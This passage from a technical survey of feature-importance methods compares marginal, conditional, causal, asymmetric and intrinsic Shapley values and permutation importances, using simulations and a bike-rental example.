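1. Add a baseline column of random numbers, independent of everything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature and measure how far each altered row lies, on average, from the training points that share its leaves.
3. Do the same for the baseline column.
4. Take the difference between the two distances for every row, and average the differences.
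5. Swap the two labels at random within each row, many times, to see how often chance alone gives an average as extreme.

A small p-value means that shuffling the feature moves rows further from the training data than shuffling an independent column does. In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. Over ten datasets of 500 rows, with 25 shuffles of each feature, the p-values for the correlated pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-value for the independent features was well above 0.5. The test also detects dependence between uncorrelated features, such as the sine and cosine of the same random angle.

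The distance-based method breaks down when there are many features, because distances become similar in high dimensions. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent features increased as the number of features rose from 10 to 250. For a prostate cancer dataset with 630 genes, Foote and Krizanc first had to compress the genes into seven components.

A small p-value is good evidence that the forest is extrapolating, but whether the importance is too high depends on what the correct value is. Foote and Krizanc use *conditional permutation importance* as the correct value. This method draws a feature's new value from its distribution given all the other features, and its result differs from ordinary permutation importance even when a model makes no errors. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, calculate both for the model $f(x) = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are Gaussian with variance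 1 and correlation $\rho$. The expected squared change in the output is 2 under marginal sampling and $2(1-\rho^2)$ under conditional sampling. At a correlation of 0.75, the values are 2 and 0.875, and neither includes extrapolation error.

Another of Foote and Krizanc's simulations provides better evidence of distortion. Six of the eight features formed two correlated blocks of three, the other two were independent, and all had the same variance. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the independent features last, whereas a model that had learned the plain sum of the features exactly would have given all eight the same marginal importance. So the forest's ranking was distorted even by the marginal standard. Conditional importance ranked the independent features first, instead of ranking all eight equally, because it discounts whatever a feature shares with others.

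### Restricting the shuffle

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the extrapolation. Their main method first converts every feature to normal scores, so that a median value becomes 0 and a value at about the 98th percentile becomes 2. To perturb temperature, it predicts the temperature score from the other scores, shuffles only the prediction errors between rows, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to degrees. A January day then gets another temperature that is plausible for January. The new rows follow the original distribution exactly if the features have a *Gaussian copula*, meaning their normal scores are jointly Gaussian.

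A rerun of Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation compared unrestricted and restricted shuffling. The true conditional importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 0.167 when they were independent and 0.033 when their correlation was 0.9. With the correlated features, unrestricted shuffling left the estimated importances for the linear model and the neural network close to their values in the independent case, and raised them for the forest. Restricted shuffling brought the estimates for the linear model and the network close to 0.033, with more variation for the forest.

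Borgonovo and colleagues blame the whole gap on unrestricted shuffling because they take the conditional value as the ground truth. But the marginal importance of the true function is 0.167 at both correlations. By that standard, the linear model and the network were about right, and only the forest's excess was an extrapolation error. Most of the apparent improvement from conditional sampling comes from estimating a different quantity.

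Their results for the Boston house prices are harder to dismiss. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features explained 92% of the variance in the test data. Under unrestricted shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots. Shuffling it increased the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. The restricted shuffle reduced that increase to 0.72. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), SHAP gave the property tax rate a contribution of 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was −1,000.

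On these data, unlike in the simulations, the random forest was much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes, whereas products of features can grow without limit. The type of model determines how much harm impossible inputs do and which features they affect.

### The reply that a function is defined everywhere

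A defender of marginal perturbation can reply that a model is a function with a value at every input, so we may evaluate it wherever we like. The formula really does return a price of −1,000. In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) accept that marginal sampling extrapolates when features are dependent, but add that it gives more insight into the model's mechanism, which they consider highly desirable for purposes such as safety.

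The reply holds when the question is about the formula itself, or when strange inputs may arrive after deployment because a sensor fails, an applicant lies or the climate changes. An engineer would want to know that a pricing model can return −1,000.

Marginal perturbation fails when someone takes the importance as a description of how the model treats actual cases. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the outcome is unrelated to both, all variances equal 1, and the model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. The model predicts 0 for every real case, and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to 3, so the feature gets an importance of 2 although it never alters a real prediction and carries no information about the outcome.

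This can happen without anyone designing it. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on data in which $x_2$ was almost a copy of $x_1$ and neither was related to the outcome. The fitted model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is nearly zero on real rows. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, but permutation importance still indicated that both features were relevant.

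A developer can also manipulate marginal importances to deceive an auditor, because two models that agree on every realistic input can have quite different importances. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe earlier work in which Slack and colleagues altered models that relied solely on a sensitive feature such as race. They changed only the outputs for unrealistic inputs, and the Shapley values then gave that feature no credit. Those values were accurate about the function as a whole, but they would have misled an auditor who wanted to know how the model treated real people.

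### Drawing the missing values from similar cases

Conditional perturbation keeps the rows realistic by changing where the replacement values come from. To find $v(\{\text{temperature}\})$ for a day of 22 degrees, an analyst first estimates the joint distribution of season, humidity and wind speed on days of 22 degrees, and then draws the missing values from it. The rest of the calculation is the same as in KernelSHAP. The distribution is hard to estimate because few days in the data, if any, are exactly 22 degrees. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* was the first to build such estimation methods into KernelSHAP. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe these methods and newer ones in a paper on their software package, *shapr*.

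One option is to assume that the features are jointly Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The conditional distribution is then Gaussian too, with

$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S \mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S \bar S}$$

Suppose temperature averages 12 degrees and humidity averages 70%, both have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is −0.6. On a day of 22 degrees, the expected humidity is 70 − 0.6 × 10 = 64%. The conditional variance is 100 − 36 = 64, so the standard deviation is 8. The analyst draws humidities from this conditional distribution instead of the overall one.

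The *kernel estimator* avoids the Gaussian assumption. It uses real background rows, as KernelSHAP does, but gives more weight to rows that resemble the case being explained. Let $D_i$ be the distance between background row $i$ and the case, measured only on the features in $S$ and adjusted for their spreads and correlations. Then

$$w_i = e^{-D_i^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, x^i_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

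The three background days used earlier gave forecasts of 310, 350 and 390 bikes, with a plain average of 350. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the estimate would be 326. In practice the sum includes only the closest rows that together make up about 95% of the total weight. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it is very large, all rows count equally and the result is the marginal value again. If it is very small, the estimate depends on a handful of rows.

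### Conditional and relative permutation importance

The same idea applies to permutation importance. König and colleagues define a family of importances that differ in which features the replacement has to respect. For any chosen set of variables $G$,

$$\text{RFI}_j^G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X))\bigr], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_G)$$

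where $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$, and the new value depends on the rest of the row and on the outcome only through $X_G$. This is *relative feature importance*. If $G$ is empty, it is ordinary permutation importance. If $G$ contains all the other features, it is conditional permutation importance.

For the rental firm, an analyst could set $G$ to season alone. A January day would then get the temperature of another winter day, regardless of humidity. The result measures how much the model relies on information in temperature that season doesn't provide. $G$ can also include variables that aren't inputs to the model. But how realistic the new rows are depends on $G$, and with season alone, the new temperature might still be implausible given the day's humidity.

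Ewald and colleagues explain that a non-zero conditional importance always means the feature carries information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. A non-zero ordinary importance doesn't guarantee this, and the model $x_1 - x_2$ is a counterexample.

Conditional importance falls when features share information. In the Gaussian example, it equals $2(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9 and approaches zero as the features become copies of each other. Two features that are vital together can therefore both look unimportant, because each can substitute for the other. Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern when they retrained the model after dropping or shuffling a feature. In a forest trained on hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation and low after retraining. The low rank shows that a new forest could predict well without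 temperature, not that the original forest made little use of it.

One remedy is to perturb related features together. Wang and colleagues did so with 8,645 hourly records of bike rentals. During the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, the joint importance of temperature, humidity and season was well above the sum of their separate importances.

### The price of estimating a conditional distribution

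Conditional Shapley values need a separate conditional distribution for every set $S$. Some methods fit a model for each set, while others train one flexible model for all of them. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) compare the samplers in their software. A Gaussian sampler is fast but handles only continuous features. Adversarial random forests can learn the joint distribution of mixed data but take more computation.

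The choice of method can greatly change the result. In the Boston regression, the normal-score method reduced the importance of land zoning from 220 to 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that imitate their dependence on one another, which reduced it only to 54. Both methods aim to keep the rows realistic, but an analyst with real data has no true value to check the results against. Jullum and colleagues offer a score that ranks estimates of $v(S)$ by how well they predict the model's output, but it doesn't measure how far the best estimate is from the true value.

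Wang and colleagues show how a restricted shuffle can fail. They let $x_2$ be a standard Gaussian variable and gave $x_1$ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $|x_2|$, so the spread of $x_1$ varies from case to case. For the model $f(x) = x_1$, the conditional importance at a single case is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Shuffling prediction errors across all rows mixes wide spreads with narrow ones and gives $x_1^2 + 1$ instead. These errors in importance cancel over the whole dataset, so the overall importance looks right even though the importances at individual cases are wrong.

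| Mean squared error in the importance of $x_1$ at single cases | Constant correlation | Varying spread |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted shuffle | 4.431 | 2.065 |
| Normal-score shuffle (Borgonovo and colleagues) | 0.011 | 2.485 |
| Full conditional distribution (Wang and colleagues) | 0.004 | 0.449 |

When the spread varied, the restricted shuffle did slightly worse than an unrestricted one. The table uses conditional importance as the ground truth, so it shows how well each method estimates that quantity but not whether it is the right quantity to estimate.

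### Credit for inputs that the model never uses

Another drawback of conditional Shapley values, seen in the copy example, is that they can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Conditional permutation importance avoids this because it changes only one input, so if the model ignores that input, no prediction changes. König and colleagues proved that the importance is then zero for every choice of $G$. A Shapley calculation also includes sets that contain the ignored input but not the one it is correlated with. In those sets, the ignored input shifts the distribution of the other, which can change the expected prediction.

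The input that the model uses can also lose credit. An example is the model $f(x) = x_1$ with Gaussian features that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.85. When $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, Rozenfeld's formula gives 0.34 to the unused input, $x_2$, and −0.14 to $x_1$, as though $x_1$ had lowered the prediction. Taufiq and colleagues computed conditional values for this model and correlation on 500 simulated cases, and the unused feature ranked as more important in over 30% of them.

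### Why conditional sampling is not interventional

Conditional sampling restores the dependence between season and temperature that the shuffle removed, but it does not account for which causes the other. If we condition on summer, the expected temperature rises to 20 degrees, just as it does under $do(\text{Season} = +1)$, because nothing in the rental firm's causal graph influences season. If we condition on a temperature of 20 degrees, summer becomes more likely, although heating the city would not change the season. In a model that used only the season input, temperature would therefore get credit even though it affects neither the model's output nor the season.

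A conditional distribution, $p(a \mid b) = p(a, b)/p(b)$, depends only on the joint distribution, not on the direction of causation. Two features could have the same joint distribution whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a hidden factor causes both. The conditional expectations, and therefore the conditional Shapley values, would be the same in all three cases, but the effects of an intervention could differ. More data and better estimators cannot recover these effects, because even the exact joint distribution does not determine them.

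### Filtering out the unrealistic rows

Taufiq and colleagues wanted to keep the marginal reading, in which an importance describes the effect of the model's inputs, without relying on outputs for impossible inputs. They define

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region of realistic inputs. It might be the region where the density of the data exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains 99.9% of the data. The definition also allows interventions in a causal model of the features. When the intervention acts only on the model's inputs, it amounts to marginal sampling with a filter. Suppose four mixed rows give forecasts of 300, 340, 900 and 320 bikes, and a classifier rejects the third row as unrealistic. The estimate is then the average of the other three, 320, instead of 465.

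They tested this on the model $f(x) = x_1$ and on an altered version that returned $x_1 + 5x_2$ outside the realistic region. Both had zero error on test data. Without the filter, $x_2$ was never the more important feature in the original model, but it was in more than half of the 500 cases in the altered one. With the filter, $x_2$ was more important in 4% of cases in the original model and about 10% in the altered one.

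A second test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a classifier that relied on race alone for realistic inputs and on two invented columns, both correlated with race, for unrealistic ones. Under both marginal and conditional Shapley values, an invented column was the top feature more often than race was. With the filter, race was the top feature for most defendants and the invented columns never were. This test favours the filter because the classifier switched its behaviour at the edge of the same estimated region that the filter used. A developer who drew the boundary elsewhere might still get past the filter.

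The 4% in the unaltered model illustrates a drawback of the filter. Rejecting unrealistic rows restores some of the dependence between inputs that marginal sampling removes, so an input the model ignores can get credit again. In the copy example, a filter that accepted only rows with $x_1 = x_2$ would reproduce the conditional values exactly. A looser filter gives values closer to the marginal ones but accepts more doubtful rows.

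Filtered marginal sampling also changes the distribution of temperature when season is fixed, and of season when temperature is fixed. Fixing the season at summer removes the frosty rows and raises the average temperature, while fixing the temperature at 20 degrees removes winter rows and makes summer more likely. The analyst has to supply a causal graph to let temperature respond to season but not the reverse.

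## Setting a feature's value and letting its effects follow

With a causal graph, an analyst can calculate how the other features would respond if one of them changed. The calculation is simplest when everything is linear. Suppose the rental firm's forecast rises by 20 bikes for each degree of temperature and falls by 5 for each percentage point of humidity. Add a humidity mechanism to the season and temperature equations given earlier, again with invented numbers:

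$$\text{Humidity} := 70 - 0.6 \times (\text{Temperature} - 12) + U_H$$

An extra degree then lowers the humidity by 0.6 points, which adds 3 bikes to the forecast. The temperature input itself adds 20, so the total effect of temperature is 23 bikes per degree.

Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, developed an early method of this kind for linear models. They add the model's prediction to the causal graph as a new variable, with an arrow from every model input, and pass the effect of $do(X_i = c)$ down the graph one equation at a time. They wanted to find the intervention that would produce a desired prediction. For example, to raise the forecast by 230 bikes, the temperature has to rise by 10 degrees. Someone who left the humidity cell unchanged would calculate a rise of 11.5 degrees, which would actually raise the forecast by 264.5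 bikes.

They tested the method on 1,000 random linear causal graphs with 70 variables each. For every graph they trained a logistic regression to sort cases into two classes, then set one feature to a value meant to put new cases in class 1. When they calculated that value as if the other features would stay fixed, only about 68% of the new cases ended up in class 1, no matter how confident a classification they aimed for. When they included that feature's effects on the others, they could raise the share as high as they wanted.

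The method assumes that the analyst knows the graph. Blöbaum and Shimizu inferred the graph for a dataset of cars from the data itself. Their method then suggested eight cylinders for a predicted 15 miles per gallon, six for 21 and four for 30. When they ignored the effect of cylinders on the other features, they got suggestions such as a negative number of cylinders.

### Drawing each feature from its causes

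Causal Shapley values apply the same idea to any kind of model and any set of features. Heskes and colleagues use the interventional value function, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. The difficult part is the distribution of the free features, meaning those outside $S$, after the intervention. If the analyst knows the whole graph and no hidden variable influences two features at once, the ordinary joint distribution is a product with one factor per feature, $P(X) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid X_{pa(j)})$, where $pa(j)$ stands for the parents, or direct causes, of feature $j$. The intervention changes this to

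$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \in \bar S} P\bigl(X_j \mid X_{pa(j) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(j) \cap S}\bigr)$$

The product now contains factors for the free features only. Wherever a parent belongs to $S$, its actual value replaces the random one.

This formula translates directly into a sampling procedure. Suppose we want $v(\{\text{season}\})$ for the same Tuesday in January as before:

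1. Fix the season at −1.
2. Visit the other features in causal order and draw each one given its parents. For the temperature, the equation gives 12 − 8 = 4 degrees, and a noise draw of +3 makes it 7. For the humidity, 7 degrees gives 73%, and a noise draw of −5 makes it 68%. The wind has no parents in this graph, so we draw it from its overall distribution and get, say, 14 km/h.
3. Run the model on the resulting row (−1, 7, 68, 14) and record the forecast.
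4. Repeat with new draws and average the forecasts.

KernelSHAP would have copied the temperature, humidity and wind from a background row, perhaps one from July. The steps after sampling are unchanged, so the Shapley values still add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$ and keep their other properties. A feature's Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only if the feature never changes the expected output, either through its own input or through its effects on other features.

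For $v(\{\text{temperature}\})$ we fix the temperature at 4 degrees. The season has no parents, so we draw the warm and the cold half of the year equally often. Half of the interventional rows therefore describe a 4-degree day in the warm half of the year, which hardly ever happens. If the temperature noise is normal with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, conditional sampling would draw the cold half about 97% of the time, because it keeps the factor $P(\text{Temperature} = 4 \mid \text{Season})$, which the intervention removes.

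### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's contribution into two parts. Take one order in which to add the features. Let $A$ be the set of features that come before feature $i$, and $R$ the set of those that come after it. Feature $i$ contributes $v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)$. Now consider a quantity in between:

$$m = \mathbb{E}[f(x_A, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_A = x_A)]$$

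To compute $m$, we write the actual value of feature $i$ into the model's input but draw the features in $R$ as if nobody had set feature $i$. Subtracting and adding $m$ gives

$$v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A) = \underbrace{m - v(A)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{v(A \cup \{i\}) - m}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Averaging each part over all orders splits the Shapley value in the same way.

Under marginal sampling, setting feature $i$ does not change how $R$ is drawn, so $m$ equals $v(A \cup \{i\})$ and the indirect part is always zero.

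For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, the contribution of feature $i$ in one order is

$$\beta_i\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid do(x_A)]\bigr) + \sum_{k \in R} \beta_k\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_k \mid do(x_A, x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[X_k \mid do(x_A)]\bigr)$$

where the first term is direct and the sum is indirect. Suppose a simpler model uses two inputs and forecasts 500 + 100 × Season + 20 × Temperature. The average forecast is 740. On a mild winter day of 7 degrees it is 540, so there are −200 bikes to share out.

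| Order | Season, direct | Season, indirect | Temperature, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season first | −100 | −160 | +60 |
| Temperature first | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | −100 | −80 | −20 |

Season gets −180 in total and temperature gets −20. The marginal values are −100 for each.

Temperature has no indirect effect here because it affects no other feature in this model, yet its causal value differs from its marginal one. When season is set before temperature, we compare the 7 degrees with the winter average of 4 instead of the yearly average of 12, and the temperature then raises the forecast. So an analyst can't turn marginal values into causal ones just by adding an indirect effect.

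Season's indirect effect is −160 when season is set first and 0 when temperature is set first, because season can't influence a temperature that has already been set. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that causal Shapley values still give a downstream feature some importance because they include cases where its cause has not been set.

### Partial knowledge of the graph

Few analysts could draw the full causal graph of their data, so Heskes and colleagues designed their method for a *causal chain graph*, which requires only an ordering of groups of features. For the rental firm, the date columns might form one group and the weather columns the next. The analyst claims that earlier groups influence later ones, but doesn't specify how the weather variables influence each other.

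The analyst also has to state where the dependence inside each group comes from. Heskes and colleagues give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. A genetic predisposition might cause both, or each might make the other worse. Treating a patient's obesity would change the apnoea only in the second case.

The sampling follows the same reasoning. If a hidden common cause ties a group together, setting one member has no effect on the rest, so we draw the free members given only the earlier groups. If the members influence one another, we also take into account the members that we have fixed:

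$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{\tau\ \text{confounded}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau)}) \times \prod_{\tau\ \text{interacting}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau)},\, x_{\tau \cap S})$$

Here $\tau$ is a group and $pa(\tau)$ is the set of its parents in earlier groups. Each parent has either its fixed value or the value just drawn for it. Suppose temperature and humidity form a group with no parents and have the joint Gaussian distribution used earlier. If we set the temperature to 22 degrees, the expected humidity stays at its average of 70% if the two features share a hidden common cause, and falls to 64% if they influence each other.

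Within a group, the analyst is choosing between marginal and conditional sampling. If all features are in one group, assuming a hidden common cause gives the marginal Shapley values, and assuming mutual influence gives the conditional ones. Conditional Shapley values therefore have an exact causal meaning when every feature influences every other. This condition precisely matches Rozenfeld's objection that conditional averaging assumes causal links in both directions.

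Neither of the two rules correctly describes the case where an analyst is sure that one of two features causes the other but doesn't know which.

Heskes and colleagues' theorem and pseudocode also differ. In the theorem, the free members of a confounded group are drawn jointly, which preserves the correlation that their common cause produces, but in the pseudocode each member is drawn separately. This does not change the average forecast of a model that adds up its inputs, but it can change the forecast of a model in which the effect of humidity depends on the temperature.

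An ordering can be easy to supply for an engineered system. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2022) describes a neural network that controls a robot arm moving a lever. KernelSHAP showed only each measurement's direct effect on the network's output. Using a partial ordering based on knowledge of the task added the indirect effects, and the paper concludes that the resulting explanations can agree better with human intuition.

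### Restricting the order instead

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, build causal knowledge into the orders in which features join. An ordinary Shapley value gives every order the same weight. An asymmetric one gives each order $\pi$ its own weight $w(\pi)$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(A_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(A_\pi)\bigr]$$

where $A_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and the weights sum to 1. In the main version, every order that places known causes before their effects has the same weight, and all other orders have weight zero. If season causes temperature, only one order of the two remains:

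$$\phi_{\text{season}} = v(\{\text{season}\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_{\text{temperature}} = v(\{\text{season, temperature}\}) - v(\{\text{season}\})$$

On the mild winter day, these are −260 and +60, the totals from the first row of the table. Season gets its whole effect, and temperature gets only the difference that 7 degrees makes on a winter day.

This gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom, which requires equal values for two features that always contribute equally to $v$. Frye and colleagues consider the axiom too restrictive. If one feature completely determines another and the two carry identical information, an analyst may want to credit only the cause, but symmetry splits the credit evenly. Without symmetry, the values still add up to the full gap, and a feature that never contributes still gets zero.

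A single known causal relation is enough to use the method. More causal knowledge rules out more orders and leaves fewer sets $S$ to evaluate. Olsen's *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* gives an example with seven features in ordered groups of one, two and four, where 20 of the 128 possible sets respect the ordering.

Frye and colleagues estimate $v$ by conditional sampling, which is less of a problem here than it would be for ordinary Shapley values. When causes always come first, the fixed features are never downstream of the free ones, so the calculation doesn't treat an effect as evidence about its cause. Heskes and colleagues proved that asymmetric values are the same under conditional and interventional sampling if all the dependence within groups comes from mutual influence. If a hidden common cause produces that dependence, the conditional version still gives a feature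 credit for changes in other features that it does not affect.

#### What different orders measure

Frye and colleagues tried their method on census records, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Its asymmetric value was larger because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses to predict income. Reading this value as the effect of sex assumes that sex causes those differences. Some of the associations could also come from how people were selected into the dataset, and conditional sampling would credit sex for those too.

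The reverse order can be used to detect discrimination. In an invented set of university applications, 62% of men and 38% of women gain admission, but only because women apply more often to the more competitive department. In a second set, men also benefit from referrals that the records don't show. Frye and colleagues trained a classifier on each set and put department before gender, so that the value for gender measured what gender adds to the prediction once the department is known. That value was practically zero in the first set and clearly above zero in the second, so the method found the discrimination without data on the referrals. To use the method this way, the analyst has to assume beforehand that choice of department is a fair reason for a difference in admissions.

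In a time series, the features are already ordered by time. Frye and colleagues studied a network that detects epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings of 178 steps each. After the first 25 steps, the asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100, while the ordinary ones varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. The low values for later steps show that these steps add little information beyond the earlier ones, but the network may still use them.

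#### Objections to both versions

Heskes and colleagues think asymmetric values can be useful when events have a clear order in time. When the causal model is uncertain, they recommend averaging over all orders, because asymmetric values can change abruptly when the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength to the graph. They show this for a model of the exclusive-or function.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both approaches. When we average over all orders, we sometimes set an effect without its cause, such as a temperature of 4 degrees while the season is still random. They call this incoherent because the low temperature in the case being explained may depend on its being winter. That seems too strong, since $do(\text{Temperature} = 4)$ is well defined and tells us what would happen if something other than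 the season cooled the city. But a manager who asks why Tuesday's forecast was low may not care about that.

Their objection to the causes-first order is more convincing. Suppose a model adds a bonus to its forecast only if it is both summer and warm. Temperature always joins after season, so it is credited with the part of the bonus that needs both, although season is just as necessary. Sun and colleagues propose treating each arrow of the graph as a player. The arrow from season to the forecast can then join after the one from temperature, so season can share the credit. They report that theirs is the only method with four properties they consider essential, one of which, externality, restates this objection as a requirement.

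### The bike-rental study

Heskes and colleagues compared the approaches on 731 days of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained boosted decision trees with XGBoost on a random 80% of the days and kept the rest for testing. The model had seven inputs: the number of days since January 2011 (the trend), the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, the wind speed, the humidity, and two columns that together encode the time of year.

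They put the trend first, then the two season columns, then the four weather columns. They assumed that the season columns share a hidden common cause and that the weather columns influence each other. They also assumed that the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which they estimated from the training data.

The marginal values attributed the seasonal rise and fall in the forecasts mainly to temperature. The causal values attributed much more of it to the main season column, and the causal values for temperature varied less.

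Two days in 2012 illustrate the difference. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Both the temperature and the predicted rentals were rather low for October and high for December.

- **Marginal values** explain both forecasts in almost the same way, mostly by the temperature.
- **Asymmetric values** put most of the weight on the season, and conditional and interventional sampling give almost the same result.
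- **Causal values** give credit to both season and temperature, and they differ between the two days.

Heskes and colleagues prefer the last of these explanations. They appeal to norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's psychological account of how people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. What is normal depends on context, so a 13-degree day is warm in December but cool in October. The marginal values compare both days with the same yearly average. Norm theory therefore supports causal values as explanations for people, although Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to confirm this. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the trees respond to would have no reason to prefer causal values.

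The example is weaker evidence for the causal part of the method. Heskes and colleagues left ordinary conditional Shapley values out of their comparison of the two days. Olsen repeated the comparison with those values included and found them "extremely similar" to the causal ones. (The code selects 9 October, though the text gives the 10th.) Conditional sampling also accounts for what is normal for the season, and it needs no causal graph. So the two days show that it helps to account for the dependence between season and temperature, but not that the direction of that dependence matters.

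Jullum and colleagues repeated the wider comparison for 146 test days, leaving out the causal values that average over all orders. The asymmetric values were close to zero for temperature and often large for the main season column. Marginal and conditional values both gave more importance to temperature. Their values for the season column were close to zero, especially under marginal sampling.

The results for season also depend on the Gaussian assumption. Olsen's code, which follows the original study, computes both season columns from the trend column, which counts the days since January 2011. In an exact causes-first calculation, fixing the trend would also fix the season, so the season columns would add nothing and get a value of zero. But a joint Gaussian distribution represents only linear association, and over two full years there is almost none between the number of days and the main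 season column. The large asymmetric values for season are therefore a product of the approximation. The trend column was presumably meant to represent growth in the number of customers, but it also contains the date, and the ordering makes it a cause of everything else.

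## Randomising mechanisms instead of values

When an analyst sets a feature to a value, the feature also gets credit for what it inherited from its own causes. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with three trains. Suppose that train A arrives ten minutes late, train B waits for A and loses another two minutes, and train C waits for B and loses one more. If B had arrived on time, C would have arrived twelve minutes earlier, but ten of those minutes came from A. B's *intrinsic* contribution is the two minutes it added.

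Janzing and colleagues also give the example of a document that three authors write in turn, each adding a section. The last author has the most influence if we consider what each could have changed, because she had the whole text in front of her. If we count only what each author added, everyone contributed one section. Similarly, if the opening section contains an error, we can blame only the person who wrote it, or also the two who failed to correct it. Janzing and colleagues accept both views, but they concentrate on the intrinsic one, which counts what each author added, because earlier work had neglected it and because it is often more useful. For example, a railway manager can do something about the two minutes that B lost on its own stretch of track, but can only recover the other ten by dealing with A.

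### Two ways to randomise a mechanism

A feature's mechanism, $X_j := f_j(PA_j, N_j)$, determines its value from its direct causes $PA_j$ and its noise $N_j$. One way to randomise the mechanism is to replace all of it with an independent draw from the feature's overall distribution. This cuts the arrows from the causes and keeps the arrows to the effects. Ay and Polani's measure of causal influence, Information Flow (2008), works this way. Applied to temperature, it could make a January day 25 degrees, and the humidity would respond. The random temperatures would vary as widely as real ones do over the whole year, so temperature would still get credit for the variation it inherits from the season.

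The other way is a *structure-preserving intervention*. It keeps the equation and the actual values of the causes, and redraws only the noise:

$$X_j := f_j(PA_j, N'_j)$$

where $N'_j$ is a fresh draw from the distribution of $N_j$. Take the same Tuesday in January as before, with 4 degrees and 80% humidity. The temperature equation gives 4 degrees for winter, so the temperature noise was zero. The humidity equation gives 74.8% at 4 degrees, so the humidity noise was +5.2. Now suppose the new temperature noise is +6. The day is still in winter, its temperature becomes 10 degrees, and its humidity falls to 76.4%, because the humidity noise stays at +5.2. With a model that adds 20 bikes per degree and subtracts 5 per point of humidity, the forecast rises by 120 + 18 = 138 bikes.

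Redrawing the noise leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. Every feature is a function of the noise terms, which are independent of each other. The new draw $N'_j$ has the same distribution as $N_j$ and is also independent of the other terms, so the joint distribution of the noise stays the same, as do the equations that produce the features from it. The procedure therefore never creates a combination of values that the causal model could not have produced by itself, whereas both value-setting and the independent draw can.

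This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equations. If the temperature varies more in winter than in summer but the analyst's equation has the same noise all year, some of the new rows will be unrealistic. The restricted shuffle of Borgonovo and colleagues, which also redraws a prediction error, has the same weakness. Their method predicts temperature from all the other features, including its effects, and keeps those features fixed, whereas a structure-preserving intervention uses only the causes of temperature and then recalculates the effects.

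### Intrinsic causal contribution

Janzing and colleagues turn this intervention into an importance by expressing the target entirely in terms of noise. For the rental model, we substitute the season equation into the temperature equation, and the temperature equation into the humidity equation. The forecast then becomes

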